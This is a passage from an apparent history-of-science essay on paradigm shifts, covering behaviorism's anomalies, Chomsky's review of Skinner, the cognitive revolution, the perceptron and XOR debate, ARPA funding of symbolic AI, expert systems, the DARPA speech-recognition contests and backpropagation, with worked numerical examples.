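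Keller and Marian Breland, former students of Skinner's, ran a business that trained animals for shows and advertisements. Breland and Breland (1961), in *The Misbehavior of Organisms*, reported that they had conditioned more than 6,000 animals of 38 species, mostly with success. But some animals learned a task and then got worse at it:

- A raccoon learned to put a coin in a metal box for food. When it had to deposit two coins, it rubbed them together for minutes and would not let go.
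- Pigs learned to carry large wooden coins to a "piggy bank". Over weeks or months, pig after pig began to drop the coins, root at them and toss them in the air, until moving four coins about six feet took ten minutes.
- Chickens learned to peck plastic capsules off a slide. About a fifth of them began to drag the capsules into the cage and pound them on the floor.

In each case the animal was treating the object as its species treats food. Raccoons rub and wash crayfish, pigs root, and chickens hammer at seed pods and insects. The Brelands called this "instinctive drift". Conditioning theory implied that the new behavior should fade, because it delayed the reward and nothing in the training required it. One pig instead became so slow that it did not earn enough food in a day, and making it hungrier made the problem worse.

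The Brelands blamed three unstated assumptions of behaviorists: that an animal arrives in the laboratory as a blank slate, that differences between species hardly matter, and that an animal can learn to connect any response with any stimulus about equally well. These assumptions had survived partly because so many experimenters used rats and pigeons in similar boxes. A standard organism had allowed fly and phage researchers to combine their results, but psychologists wanted laws for all species, and agreement among rat laboratories was poor evidence for such laws. AI researchers run a similar risk when they generalize from tests on a narrow set of tasks.

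Marian Breland Bailey recalled a warm reception from biologists and anthropologists in an interview (reproduced in CattleDog Publishing's *Marian Breland Bailey Interprets Misbehavior of Organisms*). Behavior analysts, and at first Skinner, thought the couple were abandoning behavior analysis. Conditioning researchers later fit the results into their theory. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) compared instinctive drift to Pavlovian conditioning, because food-related behavior had begun to appear before the food arrived, in response to previously neutral objects. On this account, the pig roots at the coin because the coin has come to signal food. Conditioning can then explain the behavior, but a researcher still has to know how pigs eat to predict what the pig will do.

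John Garcia directly challenged the assumption about stimuli. While studying the effects of radiation on rats, he and Robert Koelling had noticed that the animals began to avoid water from the plastic bottles in the radiation chambers. In *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, Garcia and Koelling (1966) gave rats sweet water, and each lick set off a flash and a click. Some rats then received an electric shock, and others became ill from X-rays or a drug. Afterward the experimenters tested the taste separately from the light and noise. The shocked rats avoided the bright, noisy water but drank the sweet water, while the rats that had been ill did the reverse.

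Differences in the strength of the cues or punishments don't easily explain this result. If taste were simply a stronger cue than light and noise, it should have worked better with both punishments, and if illness were a stronger punishment than shock, it should have worked better with both cues. The rats seemed ready to connect taste with illness, and sights and sounds with pain, which would be useful to an animal that has to avoid both poison and predators.

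Garcia (1981) recalled that several journals rejected the paper. Some reviewers said it used too many treatments and others too few. One complained that nobody knew how X-rays act as a punishment. This amused Garcia because the reviewer seemed to think everyone knew how shock does. His team then repeated the experiment with the size and taste of food pellets as the cues. Shocked rats avoided pellets of a particular size, and sick rats avoided a particular taste. The critics had some reason for caution because, according to *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, the 1966 experiment lacked important controls, which later studies supplied. For example, it did not rule out that a shock might make a rat wary of any noise, even one never paired with shock.

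### Chomsky's review of Skinner

People were harder to explain than rats. In *Verbal Behavior* (1957), Skinner tried to explain speech with the principles he had used for lever pressing. For example, a child who says "water" and is given some will probably say it again when thirsty. The linguist Noam Chomsky published a long and hostile review of the book in 1959.

Chomsky's central objection was that Skinner's terms have a clear meaning only in the laboratory, where an experimenter can identify the stimulus, the response and the reward separately. Suppose somebody looks at a painting and says "Dutch". Skinner could say that some subtle property of the painting had controlled the response. If the viewer had instead said that the painting clashed with the wallpaper, Skinner would have named a different property. If an observer can identify the stimulus only after hearing the response, the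 theory can't predict what the viewer will say. Chomsky made the same complaint about reinforcement, a term Skinner had stretched to cover people who talk to themselves and writers whose readers they will never meet.

Chomsky also argued that children learn language too quickly, and with too little deliberate teaching, for rewards to explain it. They soon understand and produce sentences they have never heard. He concluded that they acquire a system of rules, probably with the help of inborn abilities, and that psychologists would have to study what the learner contributes.

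The best-known behaviorist reply came from Kenneth MacCorquodale in 1970. He complained that Chomsky had attacked a mixture of behaviorist doctrines, including the idea that rewards work by reducing a drive, which was Hull's view, not Skinner's. Skinner, he argued, had offered a hypothesis about speech based on principles established in the laboratory, and did not claim to have proved it. On this view, conditioning may have shaped a remark in ordinary conversation even if we cannot name the remark's cause, just as mechanics explains a leaf's fall even though nobody can predict where it will land.

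MacCorquodale was right about Hull. But physicists trust mechanics to explain how a leaf falls because they have tested it thoroughly on simpler falling objects. Behaviorists had no comparable experiments in which conditioning taught someone the grammar of a language, so Chomsky's main objection stood.

### What triggered the change

The timing of the anomalies makes them a poor explanation for the rise of cognitive psychology. The cognitive cluster is visible on Engelen and colleagues' maps by 1961–65. When they mapped 1956–60 using only articles by authors in the behaviorist cluster, they found that the split had already begun. Miller, Bruner and Chomsky were in one group with Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, while Skinner and his colleagues at Harvard were in another. The Brelands published in 1961, and Garcia and Koelling in 1966. Latent learning was discovered early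 enough, but psychologists had by then known about it for almost thirty years.

The animal experiments also supported a different remedy, which was to study instinct and evolution. The Brelands called for this explicitly, and Garcia's experiments with rats supported a similar conclusion. Neither set of experiments gave psychologists a reason to compare the mind to a computer. The anomalies probably made behaviorism less attractive to people who already had an alternative, which is roughly the role Kuhn gave to anomalies. Chomsky's review fits the dates better, and it concerned people rather than animals. Still, cognitive psychologists' citations of Chomsky rose fastest in the late 1960s, after the new approach had become established.

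The computer gave psychologists a way to describe hidden mental processes precisely enough to test them. Behaviorists had avoided such processes because they could be studied only through introspection, which nobody could check. A computer program also stores, compares and retrieves information out of sight, but every step is explicit. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon described human problem solving as a program of this kind, so researchers could compare its steps with what people do.

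An experiment by Saul Sternberg in 1966 shows how such a test works. People memorized a short list of digits, saw another digit, and indicated as quickly as possible whether it was on the list. Each extra digit on the list added about 38 milliseconds to their response time, whether or not the digit they saw was on it. This suggests that people check the list one item at a time and continue to the end even after finding a match, since stopping at a match would reduce the time added per digit when the answer is yes. The experiment was an exemplar that other psychologists could copy by working out what response times a proposed process would produce and then measuring them.

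The main evidence against the computer as the trigger is that cognitive psychologists rarely cited computer scientists. In the late 1980s, only 8 to 10 percent of their journal citations went to journals outside psychology, compared with 15 to 19 percent for behaviorists. Engelen and colleagues found that cognitive psychologists cited six prominent journals in artificial intelligence, neuroscience and linguistics, on average, no more than ten times a year per journal. Behaviorists may have cited outside journals more partly because the main psychology journals had turned toward cognitive work. Psychologists could also take the idea of information processing from computer science without following its journals. The computer is therefore the most plausible trigger, although citation counts cannot confirm it.

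New students sustained the shift to cognitive psychology but did not start it. In 1961–65 the median age of the 25 most-cited authors was 47 in the cognitive cluster and 46.5 in the behaviorist one, compared with 53.5 for leading psychologists elsewhere, so both approaches were attracting young people. The cognitive cluster became clearly younger only in 1966–70, when its median age was about 43 and the behaviorists' was about 51. By the late 1980s the leading cognitive psychologists had a median age of 57.5 and were older than the behaviorists. New journals did not start the shift either. *Cognitive Psychology* and *Cognition* date from 1970 and later, whereas behaviorists had founded the *Journal of the Experimental Analysis of Behavior* in 1958.

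Between 1961–65 and 1971–75, cognitive psychologists' share on the top-800 maps rose from 18 to 26 percent, while the behaviorists' share barely changed. Psychoanalysts lost the most, falling from 15–17 percent of citations to 5–6 percent, and mental testers declined too. The behaviorists' steep decline began in the late 1970s. By then they were citing the general psychology journals much less, perhaps because it had become harder to publish there. In the 1980s their share was higher on the largest maps than on the smallest. Engelen and colleagues suggest that after the leaders had moved on, many less prominent psychologists kept using the methods they had learned as students.

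### Whether there was a revolution

Sandy Hobbs, Burman's opponent in the 2009 debate, thinks the cognitive revolution is a myth. He argues that there was no regime to overthrow. Psychoanalysis and Gestalt psychology flourished alongside behaviorism, the behaviorists themselves had rival theories, and research on attention and animal cognition was common throughout. Hobbs adds that radical behaviorism has grown since the 1950s. He suspects that cognitive psychologists tell the story because it lets them pretend to have the unified paradigm that psychology lacks. Burman replies that behaviorists did control the profession's resources in North America, and that "revolution" is a useful word for their loss of that control, even if it does not describe what happened in Europe.

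Other counts of citations and keywords have produced conflicting results. *A new perspective on trends in psychology* (Zagaria and Lombardi, 2024) reviews the main ones. In 1993 Patrick Friman and colleagues compared citations to four leading journals from each of the cognitive, behaviorist and psychoanalytic schools for the years 1979 to 1988. Citations to the cognitive journals increased, but the behaviorist and psychoanalytic journals were not far behind, so the team saw no clear change of paradigm. In 1999 Richard Robins and colleagues searched psychology's four leading general journals for keywords. Cognitive work had grown from about 3 percent of articles in the early 1950s to nearly 18 percent in the mid-1990s, while behaviorist work had declined.

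Part of the disagreement comes from Friman's use of raw counts in a growing field. In Engelen and colleagues' largest maps, the behaviorists' share of citations fell from 16 to 9 percent between 1976–80 and 1986–90, but the number of citations to them fell only from roughly 117,000 to 94,000. Friman's study also began after the cognitive psychologists' fastest growth was over.

Spear, in *Prominent Schools or Other Active Specialties?*, objects to asking which school is dominant, because the question assumes psychology is a single discipline. Even when a school's share reached 18 percent, most articles in the leading journals were about something else. Spear thinks cognitive psychology grew as a new specialty alongside the others, and finds that neuroscience grew in much the same way. Zagaria and Lombardi, who followed the field to 2020, think that neuroscience may now be the most influential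 approach and that psychology still has no paradigm.

Hobbs and Spear seem right about psychology as a whole. Among experimenters who studied learning and memory, "revolution" is a fair description of the change in theory, since most of them stopped trying to explain behavior by conditioning alone, but it overstates the change in their standards of evidence. Sternberg, for example, studied how people searched their memories by timing their answers rather than asking them to describe the search, and Watson would not have objected to the data.

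## Symbolic AI and the defeat of early neural networks, 1956 to 1987

The problem-solving program that Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon described to psychologists in 1958 came from another young field, artificial intelligence (AI). Several of AI's founders had met at a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, and researchers soon divided over how to build an intelligent machine. Most of the field's leaders favored symbolic AI, in which a program applies explicit rules to symbols. Others built neural networks, which consist of many simple units loosely modeled on brain cells, and trained them on examples. Symbolic AI had prevailed in the United States by about 1965 and stayed dominant for about twenty years. Most people working on neural networks had already moved to other things before the 1969 mathematical proof that is popularly blamed for the defeat of neural networks.

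### Rules and perceptrons

A symbolic program might store the facts that Ann is a parent of Bob and that Bob is a parent of Carl. It might also store the rule that if X is a parent of Y and Y is a parent of Z, then X is a grandparent of Z. The program matches the rule to the facts, fills in the names and adds the fact that Ann is a grandparent of Carl. It would do the same with any other names, because only the form of the expressions matters. Somebody had to write the rule, but anyone can read it and see how the program reached its answer.

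Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, took the other approach with a machine he called the perceptron. Its basic unit receives several inputs, each 0 or 1, multiplies each one by an adjustable weight and adds up the results. If the sum reaches a threshold the unit outputs 1, and otherwise it outputs 0. Nobody writes a rule for the task. A trainer shows the machine an example, compares its output with the correct one and adjusts the weights. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, gives the adjustment as

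change in weight = learning rate × (correct output − actual output) × input.

Suppose a unit with two inputs should compute AND, which means it should output 1 only when both inputs are 1. Its threshold is 1.5, both weights start at 0.5, and the learning rate is 0.5. When both inputs are 1, the weighted sum is only 1, so the unit wrongly outputs 0. The learning rule then raises each weight by 0.5, to 1. The sum is now 2 when both inputs are 1 and at most 1 otherwise, so the unit computes AND correctly after one correction.

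Rosenblatt proved in 1960 that if some setting of the weights solves a problem, this procedure will find a solution in a finite number of steps. The theorem attracted many researchers to the field, but it doesn't show which problems have a solution.

The first large perceptron, the Mark 1, filled a room. It had 400 light sensors, wired at random to 512 "association units", which fed eight output units. Only the last set of connections could learn, and electric motors turned the dials that stored their weights. At a 1958 press event, Rosenblatt simulated a perceptron on an ordinary computer, and it learned to tell whether a square was on the left or the right of its field of view. The New York Times reported that the Navy, which was paying for the project, expected later versions to walk, talk and be conscious of their own existence. But the perceptron sorted images by how much they overlapped,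 so it could not recognize a square on the left and a square on the right as the same shape. Rosenblatt acknowledged this in his papers.

### Newell and Simon's hypothesis

Newell and Simon (1975) gave symbolic AI its boldest general statement in their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. The lecture described a "physical symbol system", a machine that combines symbols into expressions and has processes for creating, changing and destroying those expressions. An expression can stand for an object or for a process the machine can carry out. A general-purpose computer comes close to meeting the definition, especially if it runs LISP, a language that John McCarthy, another of AI's founders, created for manipulating symbols.

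Their hypothesis was that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". They meant that anything with general intelligence, including a person, will turn out on analysis to be a physical symbol system, and that any such system, if it is large enough, can be organized to show general intelligence. They compared the hypothesis to plate tectonics and the germ theory of disease, short qualitative statements that had provided the framework for whole sciences.

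The evidence for sufficiency was a growing collection of programs. The Logic Theorist, which Newell and Simon presented at Dartmouth, proved theorems in logic using heuristics, or rules of thumb, to choose promising steps instead of trying every possible one. The General Problem Solver separated the method of searching for a solution from the details of any particular task. Chess programs went from barely managing legal moves to competing with serious amateurs within ten or fifteen years. Newell and Simon relied on psychology for evidence of necessity. They had recorded people thinking aloud as they solved problems and written programs that modeled the steps.

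This evidence supported sufficiency much better than necessity, and it was much stronger for narrow tasks than for general intelligence. Even if a program reproduces someone's reasoning step by step, a quite different mechanism could be producing that reasoning in the person. Newell and Simon also counted "the absence of specific competing hypotheses" as evidence for their hypothesis. They considered behaviorism and Gestalt psychology, but found both too vague to explain intelligent behavior in complex tasks. They did not mention neural networks there, and Olazaran thinks the way the perceptron debate had ended did a good deal to make it seem that there was no alternative.

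### The XOR limit

Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at MIT, had argued with Rosenblatt at conferences since the late 1950s. In the early 1960s Minsky and the mathematician Seymour Papert set out to prove what perceptrons could not do, and in 1969 they published their results in the book *Perceptrons*.

The simplest example of the problem is a function called exclusive or, or XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Call the weights *a* and *b* and the threshold *t*. To compute XOR, a single unit would have to meet four conditions:

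- With both inputs at 0 the sum is 0, and the output must be 0, so *t* is greater than 0.
- With only the first input at 1 the output must be 1, so *a* is at least *t*.
- With only the second input at 1 the output must be 1, so *b* is at least *t*.
- With both inputs at 1 the output must be 0, so *a* + *b* is less than *t*.

The second and third conditions make *a* + *b* at least 2*t*, which is more than *t* because *t* is positive. This contradicts the fourth condition, so no weights will work, however long the network is trained.

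Adding one "hidden" unit between the inputs and the output lets the network compute exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of the two inputs is 1. The hidden unit fires only when both inputs are 1, and it connects to the output unit with a weight of −2. Each input also connects directly to the output unit with a weight of 1, and the output unit has a threshold of 0.5.

| First input | Second input | Hidden unit | Sum at the output unit | Output |
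|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

Rosenblatt's machine already had a middle layer, made up of association units. The connections into this layer were fixed, but a unit wired to both inputs could do the hidden unit's job. So Minsky and Papert needed a more general result. They were interested in what a machine can do by combining local information, so they required each association unit to take input from only a small part of the image. Then they asked how much of the image a unit would need as input for the perceptron to solve a given problem.

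They proved that computing parity, or whether the number of active points is odd, requires at least one unit that receives input from the entire image. XOR is parity with two points. They also studied connectedness, or whether all the active points belong to one figure. Suppose four figures differ only at their left and right ends, and no association unit receives input from both ends. The first figure is in two pieces. Changing either end alone joins them, but changing both leaves the figure in two pieces again. To classify the first three figures correctly, a perceptron needs each change alone to raise its sum above the threshold. The same contradiction as in XOR follows, because both changes together raise the sum even higher and the perceptron wrongly classifies the fourth figure as connected.

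These proofs are correct, but they apply only to perceptrons with one layer of adjustable weights. Researchers had known since at least 1961 that networks with several layers can compute any logical function, including XOR and parity, but nobody had a reliable rule for training more than one layer. When the output is wrong, Rosenblatt's rule does not identify which weights in the earlier layers caused the error. Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement" that extending the perceptron to many layers would be "sterile", and they called confirming or rejecting it an important research problem. Other researchers rejected it in the 1980s, when a training method called backpropagation revived neural networks.

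### How the debate closed

Many readers took the book to mean that the whole neural network approach was a dead end. In a later article, Olazaran calls this the "official interpretation" and argues that it resulted from the rise of symbolic AI as an institution, with its own system for distributing money and authority. People who already had a successful alternative treated the question of whether networks with several layers would work as settled, although the mathematics had not answered it.

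David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, replied to Minsky and Papert in 1970 that people are bad at judging parity and connectedness too. Nobody can tell at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots, and Rosenblatt was trying to imitate human perception. Block added that the simple perceptron was only meant as a first step. Minsky and Papert had a good answer to the point about people, because a short program on an ordinary computer solves both problems with very little memory, but they had no comparable answer about networks with several layers.

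By then hardly anyone was left to continue the argument. The other two main American groups had both given up neural networks around 1965 or 1966, according to members Olazaran interviewed. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University had invented a training rule that worked very well in adaptive antennas, so the group moved into signal processing. The group at the Stanford Research Institute hired one of Minsky's students, learned LISP from him and built a robot called Shakey on symbolic principles. Rosenblatt kept working on perceptrons with less and less money until he died in a boating accident in 1971.

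Given these dates, the book was probably not the trigger. Its arguments had circulated for years, so they may have discouraged people before 1969, but the researchers themselves gave another reason. Widrow told Olazaran that his group "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded" in training several layers. Charles Rosen of the Stanford Research Institute called this the most critical problem and said his group had never solved it either. Rosenblatt had listed it as an open problem in 1962.

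Olazaran gives this obstacle less weight than it deserves. He works in a tradition of sociology which holds that technical superiority cannot explain how a scientific controversy ended, because the controversy itself decides which side is superior. This assumption rules out in advance the simplest explanation, that neural networks lost because they did not work well enough. His own interviews suggest that this was a large part of the reason. But the failure of three groups to find a training rule in a few years was weak evidence that none existed. Individual researchers were sensible to change subjects, but the field converged prematurely when it concluded that neural networks were hopeless. Cardon, Cointet and Mazières write in *Neurons spike back* that symbolic researchers long "mocked and ostracized" people who continued to work on neural networks.

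### ARPA's money

The other large difference between the two sides was funding. The US government set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later renamed DARPA) in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. Olazaran cites an estimate by the sociologist James Fleck that ARPA supplied about 75 percent of American funding for AI in the ten years from 1964. It concentrated the money in a few centers, so those centers also had most of the computers. The neural network group at the Stanford Research Institute did not get a computer for simulations until 1964, late in its project.

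*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) describes how ARPA chose whom to fund. J. C. R. Licklider, who directed its early computing programs, believed in funding people rather than projects. In 1963 ARPA gave MIT 2.2 million dollars (more than 20 million in 2023 dollars), and much of it went to Minsky. For the next three decades, grants of two or three million dollars a year, with few conditions attached, went to leading researchers at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon University, where Newell and Simon worked.

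The recipients also helped decide what ARPA would fund next. Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's, recalled that in the early 1970s, 20 or 30 of them, including Newell, McCarthy and Minsky, would meet for a few days to discuss science and help the agency plan its next year or two of projects. He said that outsiders saw the system as highly political, with students of Newell, Simon or Minsky automatically "in". Because ARPA was taking advice from the people it funded, its preference for symbolic AI was poor independent evidence that the approach was better.

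ARPA's staff protected the same circle when budgets tightened. Around 1970 Congress began to require that military research have a direct military use. According to a colleague, Rosenblatt's grants, once worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, "melted like summer snow" as a result. The symbolic researchers knew almost nothing about military needs either, but ARPA's staff wrote the justifications for them. Feigenbaum remembered that the staff found the researchers' own attempts to explain the relevance of their work silly.

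It's unclear how much more Rosenblatt could have done with ARPA's money. His main supporter, the Office of Naval Research, typically had $40,000 or $50,000 for a project. Marvin Denicoff, who worked there, told Olazaran that it was too easy to assume a larger grant would have produced more progress. Another former official, Marshall Yovits, thought a large perceptron would have been pointless with the technology of the time. Building a bigger machine would not have removed the limits of having a single layer, but steady funding might have kept more people looking for a way to train several. ARPA had also begun building up its symbolic centers before neural network researchers gave up, so money was probably part of what triggered the shift to symbolic AI, together with the lack of a training rule.

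### Rival camps within symbolic AI

The winners probably did not have a paradigm of their own. Koch and Peterson, who draw on archives and 45 interviews, think AI remained a set of competing camps until the late 1980s, each with a charismatic leader. Newell and Simon wanted programs that solve problems the way people do. McCarthy wanted programs that reason by strict logic, and he left MIT to found his own group at Stanford. Minsky thought intelligence comes from many limited modules working together and that logic would never be enough. McCarthy complained that the leaders kept "separate empires" and did not talk to one another as much as they should.

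The camps had no agreed way to settle their differences. Some researchers valued resemblance to human thought, others mathematical rigor, and psychologists knew too little about the mind to say whose program resembled it more. Computers were also too weak for realistic tests, so researchers worked on "toy problems", such as a puzzle about moving disks between pegs or a simulated world of blocks. Success on these seldom carried over to harder tasks, because the number of possibilities a program must search grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

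This account fits with Olazaran's better than it first appears to. Symbolic researchers agreed on a method, writing programs that manipulate symbols on digital computers, usually in LISP, and they agreed that neural networks were not worth pursuing. They had not agreed on a theory of intelligence or on a standard for judging one, so Newell and Simon's hypothesis seems more like one group's research program than a belief shared by the whole field. Outsiders who looked only at the dispute over perceptrons would have thought the field more united than its members knew it to be.

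### Chess as the fruit fly of AI

Chess came closest to giving these camps a shared problem. In 1965 the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod, who had to justify spending expensive computer time on chess, called it the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists used as their standard organism. Simon put the comparison into print in 1973. Chess has clear rules and a clear goal, and, as the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's points out, tournament players have numerical ratings that can also measure a machine's progress. It also had prestige. The Computer History Museum traces its appeal to a long philosophical tradition that treats logic as the basis of human intelligence.

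Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, explains how the choice worked out. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described two ways to program chess. Type A programs search essentially every line of play to a certain depth, while Type B programs follow only the promising lines, as strong human players do. Shannon preferred Type B and expected Type A programs to be slow and weak, but the only method he worked out in detail, minimax, was Type A.

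A minimax program looks a fixed number of moves ahead and scores each resulting position. Higher scores are better for White and lower scores are better for Black. The simplest scoring method adds up the pieces, with 1 point for a pawn, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. The program then works backward, assuming each side picks its best option. Suppose White can make either of two moves. After the first, Black's two replies lead to scores of 1 and 0. After the second, they lead to −5 and 3. Black would choose the lower score each time, so the first move is worth 0 to White and the second −5, and White should play the first.

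A refinement called alpha-beta pruning lets the program skip some positions. Once it has calculated that the first move is worth 0 and that Black can answer the second with a score of −5, it can reject the second move without evaluating Black's other reply. Assigning the scores requires some knowledge of chess, but the rest of the procedure is mechanical.

Minimax was easy to program and hard to break, and it played better on every new generation of computers without anyone having to understand chess better. After a minimax program called Chess 4.0 won the main American computer championship in the early 1970s, programmers almost completely abandoned Type B. Ensmenger criticizes the tournaments for rewarding fast, deep search, which taught researchers little about how people think or about any problem other than chess. Computer chess produced a great many papers but few theoretical insights.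 Fly geneticists had also neglected some questions, but their maps led to findings about heredity in general.

The criticism is convincing for chess itself, where programs were judged on winning and programmers found a way to win without answering the original question. But Ensmenger goes too far in suggesting that deep search came to dominate AI as a whole. Work on language, vision and robots continued throughout, and the most commercially successful branch of symbolic AI relied on specialized knowledge, which minimax programs mostly lacked. Chess also gave researchers evidence that playing it well is a poor test of general intelligence. Shannon had predicted that a good chess machine would force people either to admit that machines can think or to narrow their idea of thinking, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by searching.

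### Expert systems and the collapse of the late 1980s

The branch that relied on specialized knowledge built expert systems, which Feigenbaum pioneered. A programmer interviewed a human expert, wrote down what the expert knew as facts and if-then rules, and gave the computer a procedure for drawing conclusions from them. This worked well in narrow fields. Expert systems could interpret the output of a mass spectrometer, an instrument that helps chemists identify molecules, or determine which loans a bank customer qualified for. From the late 1970s, investors put large sums into companies that promised much harder applications, such as medical diagnosis. When Japan announced a ten-year plan to build supercomputers for AI, DARPA responded with its own billion-dollar program.

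Expert systems were brittle, meaning that they failed badly on cases their rules didn't cover. Koch and Peterson repeat the story of a medical system that diagnosed a man with a disease of the female reproductive system because nobody had entered a rule linking such diseases to a patient's sex. A programmer could add the missing rule, but doctors rely on endless common knowledge that they never need to state, and people had to enter every piece of it by hand. The failures counted against the practical promise of Newell and Simon's hypothesis more than against the hypothesis itself, because a much larger or better organized system might still have succeeded, though nobody knew how to build one.

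By 1984 Minsky and Roger Schank, a leading researcher on language, were warning the public that expert systems were fifteen-year-old technology with limited intelligence. Sales continued for a few more years, but the systems failed to deliver what their sellers had promised, cheap personal computers undercut them, and the market collapsed in the late 1980s. Start-ups closed, and DARPA's unconditional grants and many academic jobs disappeared.

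Koch and Peterson blame the scale of the collapse on the lack of a regular way to measure progress. DARPA's program managers often lacked the technical knowledge to judge the work, and grantees avoided embarrassing one another in front of them, so a manager might judge the work by how nervous the speaker looked. McCarthy called for more rigorous evaluation in his 1984 presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. Paul Cohen and Adele Howe published detailed advice on evaluation in 1988, after much of the funding had gone.

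## From symbolic AI to deep learning, 1987 to the present

In 1987 DARPA, the defense agency that had paid for most American work on symbolic AI, began scoring rival speech recognition programs on recordings their developers had not heard. Programs that learned from data beat programs built on rules. The tests helped to end symbolic AI's dominance, and similar ones gradually spread through the field. For about 25 years researchers used many learning methods, and none was clearly best. In 2012 a neural network won an image recognition contest by a wide margin, and most of the field turned to deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers.

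### The DARPA speech contests

In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, compared the appeal of speech recognition to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline, and American funding for it largely stopped. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, recall that evaluation "was not a thing" when Church was a student in the late 1970s. They think that by the mid-1980s nobody in America could have funded a program without evaluation.

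Koch and Peterson describe how DARPA got around the problem. In 1985 Allen Sears, a program manager with a small budget, proposed a competition in which each team's program would transcribe the same kind of unseen recordings. The team that transcribed the most words correctly would get the grant, and every team had to share its methods. Charles Wayne, who came from the National Security Agency, ran the first contest in 1987.

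Carnegie Mellon University entered a rule-based system, and the company BBN entered a statistical one called a hidden Markov model. The model treats speech as a chain of hidden states, roughly the successive parts of each sound. Each state has a probability of leading to the next and a probability of producing a given stretch of audio. BBN's program estimated these probabilities from recordings and their transcripts alone, so nobody had to mark by hand where one sound ended and the next began. It then searched for the words most likely to have produced a new recording. The method dated from the 1960s, and linguists had dismissed it as "dumb engineering".

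BBN won narrowly in 1987. Five more teams joined the following year, and the statistical approach won clearly. The 1987 result looks weaker in light of the test record. Pallett reports in *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures* that BBN's program transcribed 100 sentences from four speakers in March 1987, and Carnegie Mellon's transcribed a different 100 sentences from ten other speakers about a month later. BBN probably had the easier test, because it had trained its program on those four voices. In June 1988 every team used the same 300 sentences from 12 speakers, although some programs still had the advantage of having been trained on the speakers' voices.

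The organizers also had to agree on what counted as an error. A program can replace a word, leave one out or add one, so

word error rate = (replaced words + missing words + added words) ÷ words spoken.

If someone says "list the ships in port" and the program prints "list ships in the port", it has dropped one word and added another. That is two errors in five words, an error rate of 40 percent. In 1987 BBN's program printed "San Diego" as two words where the official list treated it as one, and Carnegie Mellon's program labeled some words with a pronunciation number. The National Bureau of Standards therefore set a list of 991 permitted words and wrote scoring software for everyone.

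Error rates also depend on how many words a program has to choose from at each point. With a grammar that allowed about 9 next words on average, BBN's system got 1.4 percent of words wrong. It got 7.5 percent wrong with about 60 possible words, and 32.4 percent wrong when any of 1,000 words could come next. Without standard grammars, two laboratories could each have reported a figure that made its own program look better.

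### Why a score settled the matter

The camps within symbolic AI had never agreed on a standard for judging programs, but in speech recognition, both sides accepted that a program should get the words right. Programs were tested on new recordings, so a team could not tune its program to them, and it could not easily change the goal after a bad result.

The score was crude because it ignored meaning and gave "the" the same weight as the name of a ship. It measured only how well programs transcribed speech, so a linguist could lose the contest and still believe that rules describe how people understand speech. But DARPA was paying for transcription. By April 1988 Carnegie Mellon had results from Sphinx, its own new system, which used hidden Markov models.

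BBN's system also used expert knowledge, in the form of a phonetic dictionary, and the contests helped researchers find out which expert knowledge was useful. In *Combining Multiple Knowledge Sources for Continuous Speech Recognition*, Schwartz, Barry and colleagues (1989) were surprised to find that adding alternative pronunciations to the dictionary made recognition worse. The statistical model already captured most of the variation, and the extra pronunciations made different words look more alike. At BBN's suggestion, Carnegie Mellon removed the alternatives from Sphinx, which then performed dramatically better.

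One researcher complained that formal testing was like being in first grade again. But groups began taking part without funding, and people who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing their own programs every hour. Benchmarks spread to language processing, document search and computer vision. In 1993 Bell Labs released MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that became one of the most famous datasets in the field. In time, the main machine learning conferences and journals came to expect a top benchmark result from most papers.

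The contests are good evidence that a common score can trigger convergence. Hidden Markov models had been available for two decades, but speech researchers did not turn to statistics until just after the contests. Faster computers and more recordings were also necessary. In the 1990s, most of AI came to share a standard of success and a preference for learning from data, but no single favored method. Decision trees, which sort cases by a series of simple questions, were popular early in the decade. Support vector machines, which separate two classes by the widest possible gap, took over in the mid-1990s, and several kinds of Bayesian model followed. All were about equally accurate on the data and computers of the time. Qualities other than accuracy, such as how many examples a method needed, also still mattered in journals and to theorists.

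### Backpropagation

Neural networks were one of these competing methods. They had returned in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a way to train networks with several layers. Others had found versions of it before. Backpropagation, as researchers call it, solved the problem that had defeated the neural network groups of the 1960s, which was how to tell which of the earlier weights had caused an error. It works as follows:

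1. Feed an example forward through the network and compare the output with the correct answer.
2. Calculate how much the error would change if each output unit's sum changed slightly. This is the unit's error signal.
3. Work backward. A hidden unit's error signal is the sum, over the units it feeds, of their error signals times the connecting weights, multiplied by how strongly the hidden unit responds to a small change in its own input.
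4. Change each weight by −(learning rate) × (error signal of the receiving unit) × (output of the sending unit).
5. Repeat with many examples.

Suppose a network has one input, one hidden unit and one output unit, and each unit outputs the weighted sum of its inputs. The input is 1, the first weight is 0.5 and the second is 2, so the hidden unit outputs 0.5 and the network outputs 1. The correct answer is 2. If the error is half the square of the difference, the output unit's error signal is 1 − 2 = −1, and the hidden unit's is −1 × 2 = −2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the second weight rises by 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 to 2.05 and the first by 0.1 × 2 × 1 to 0.7. The network now outputs about 1.44, which is closer to 2.

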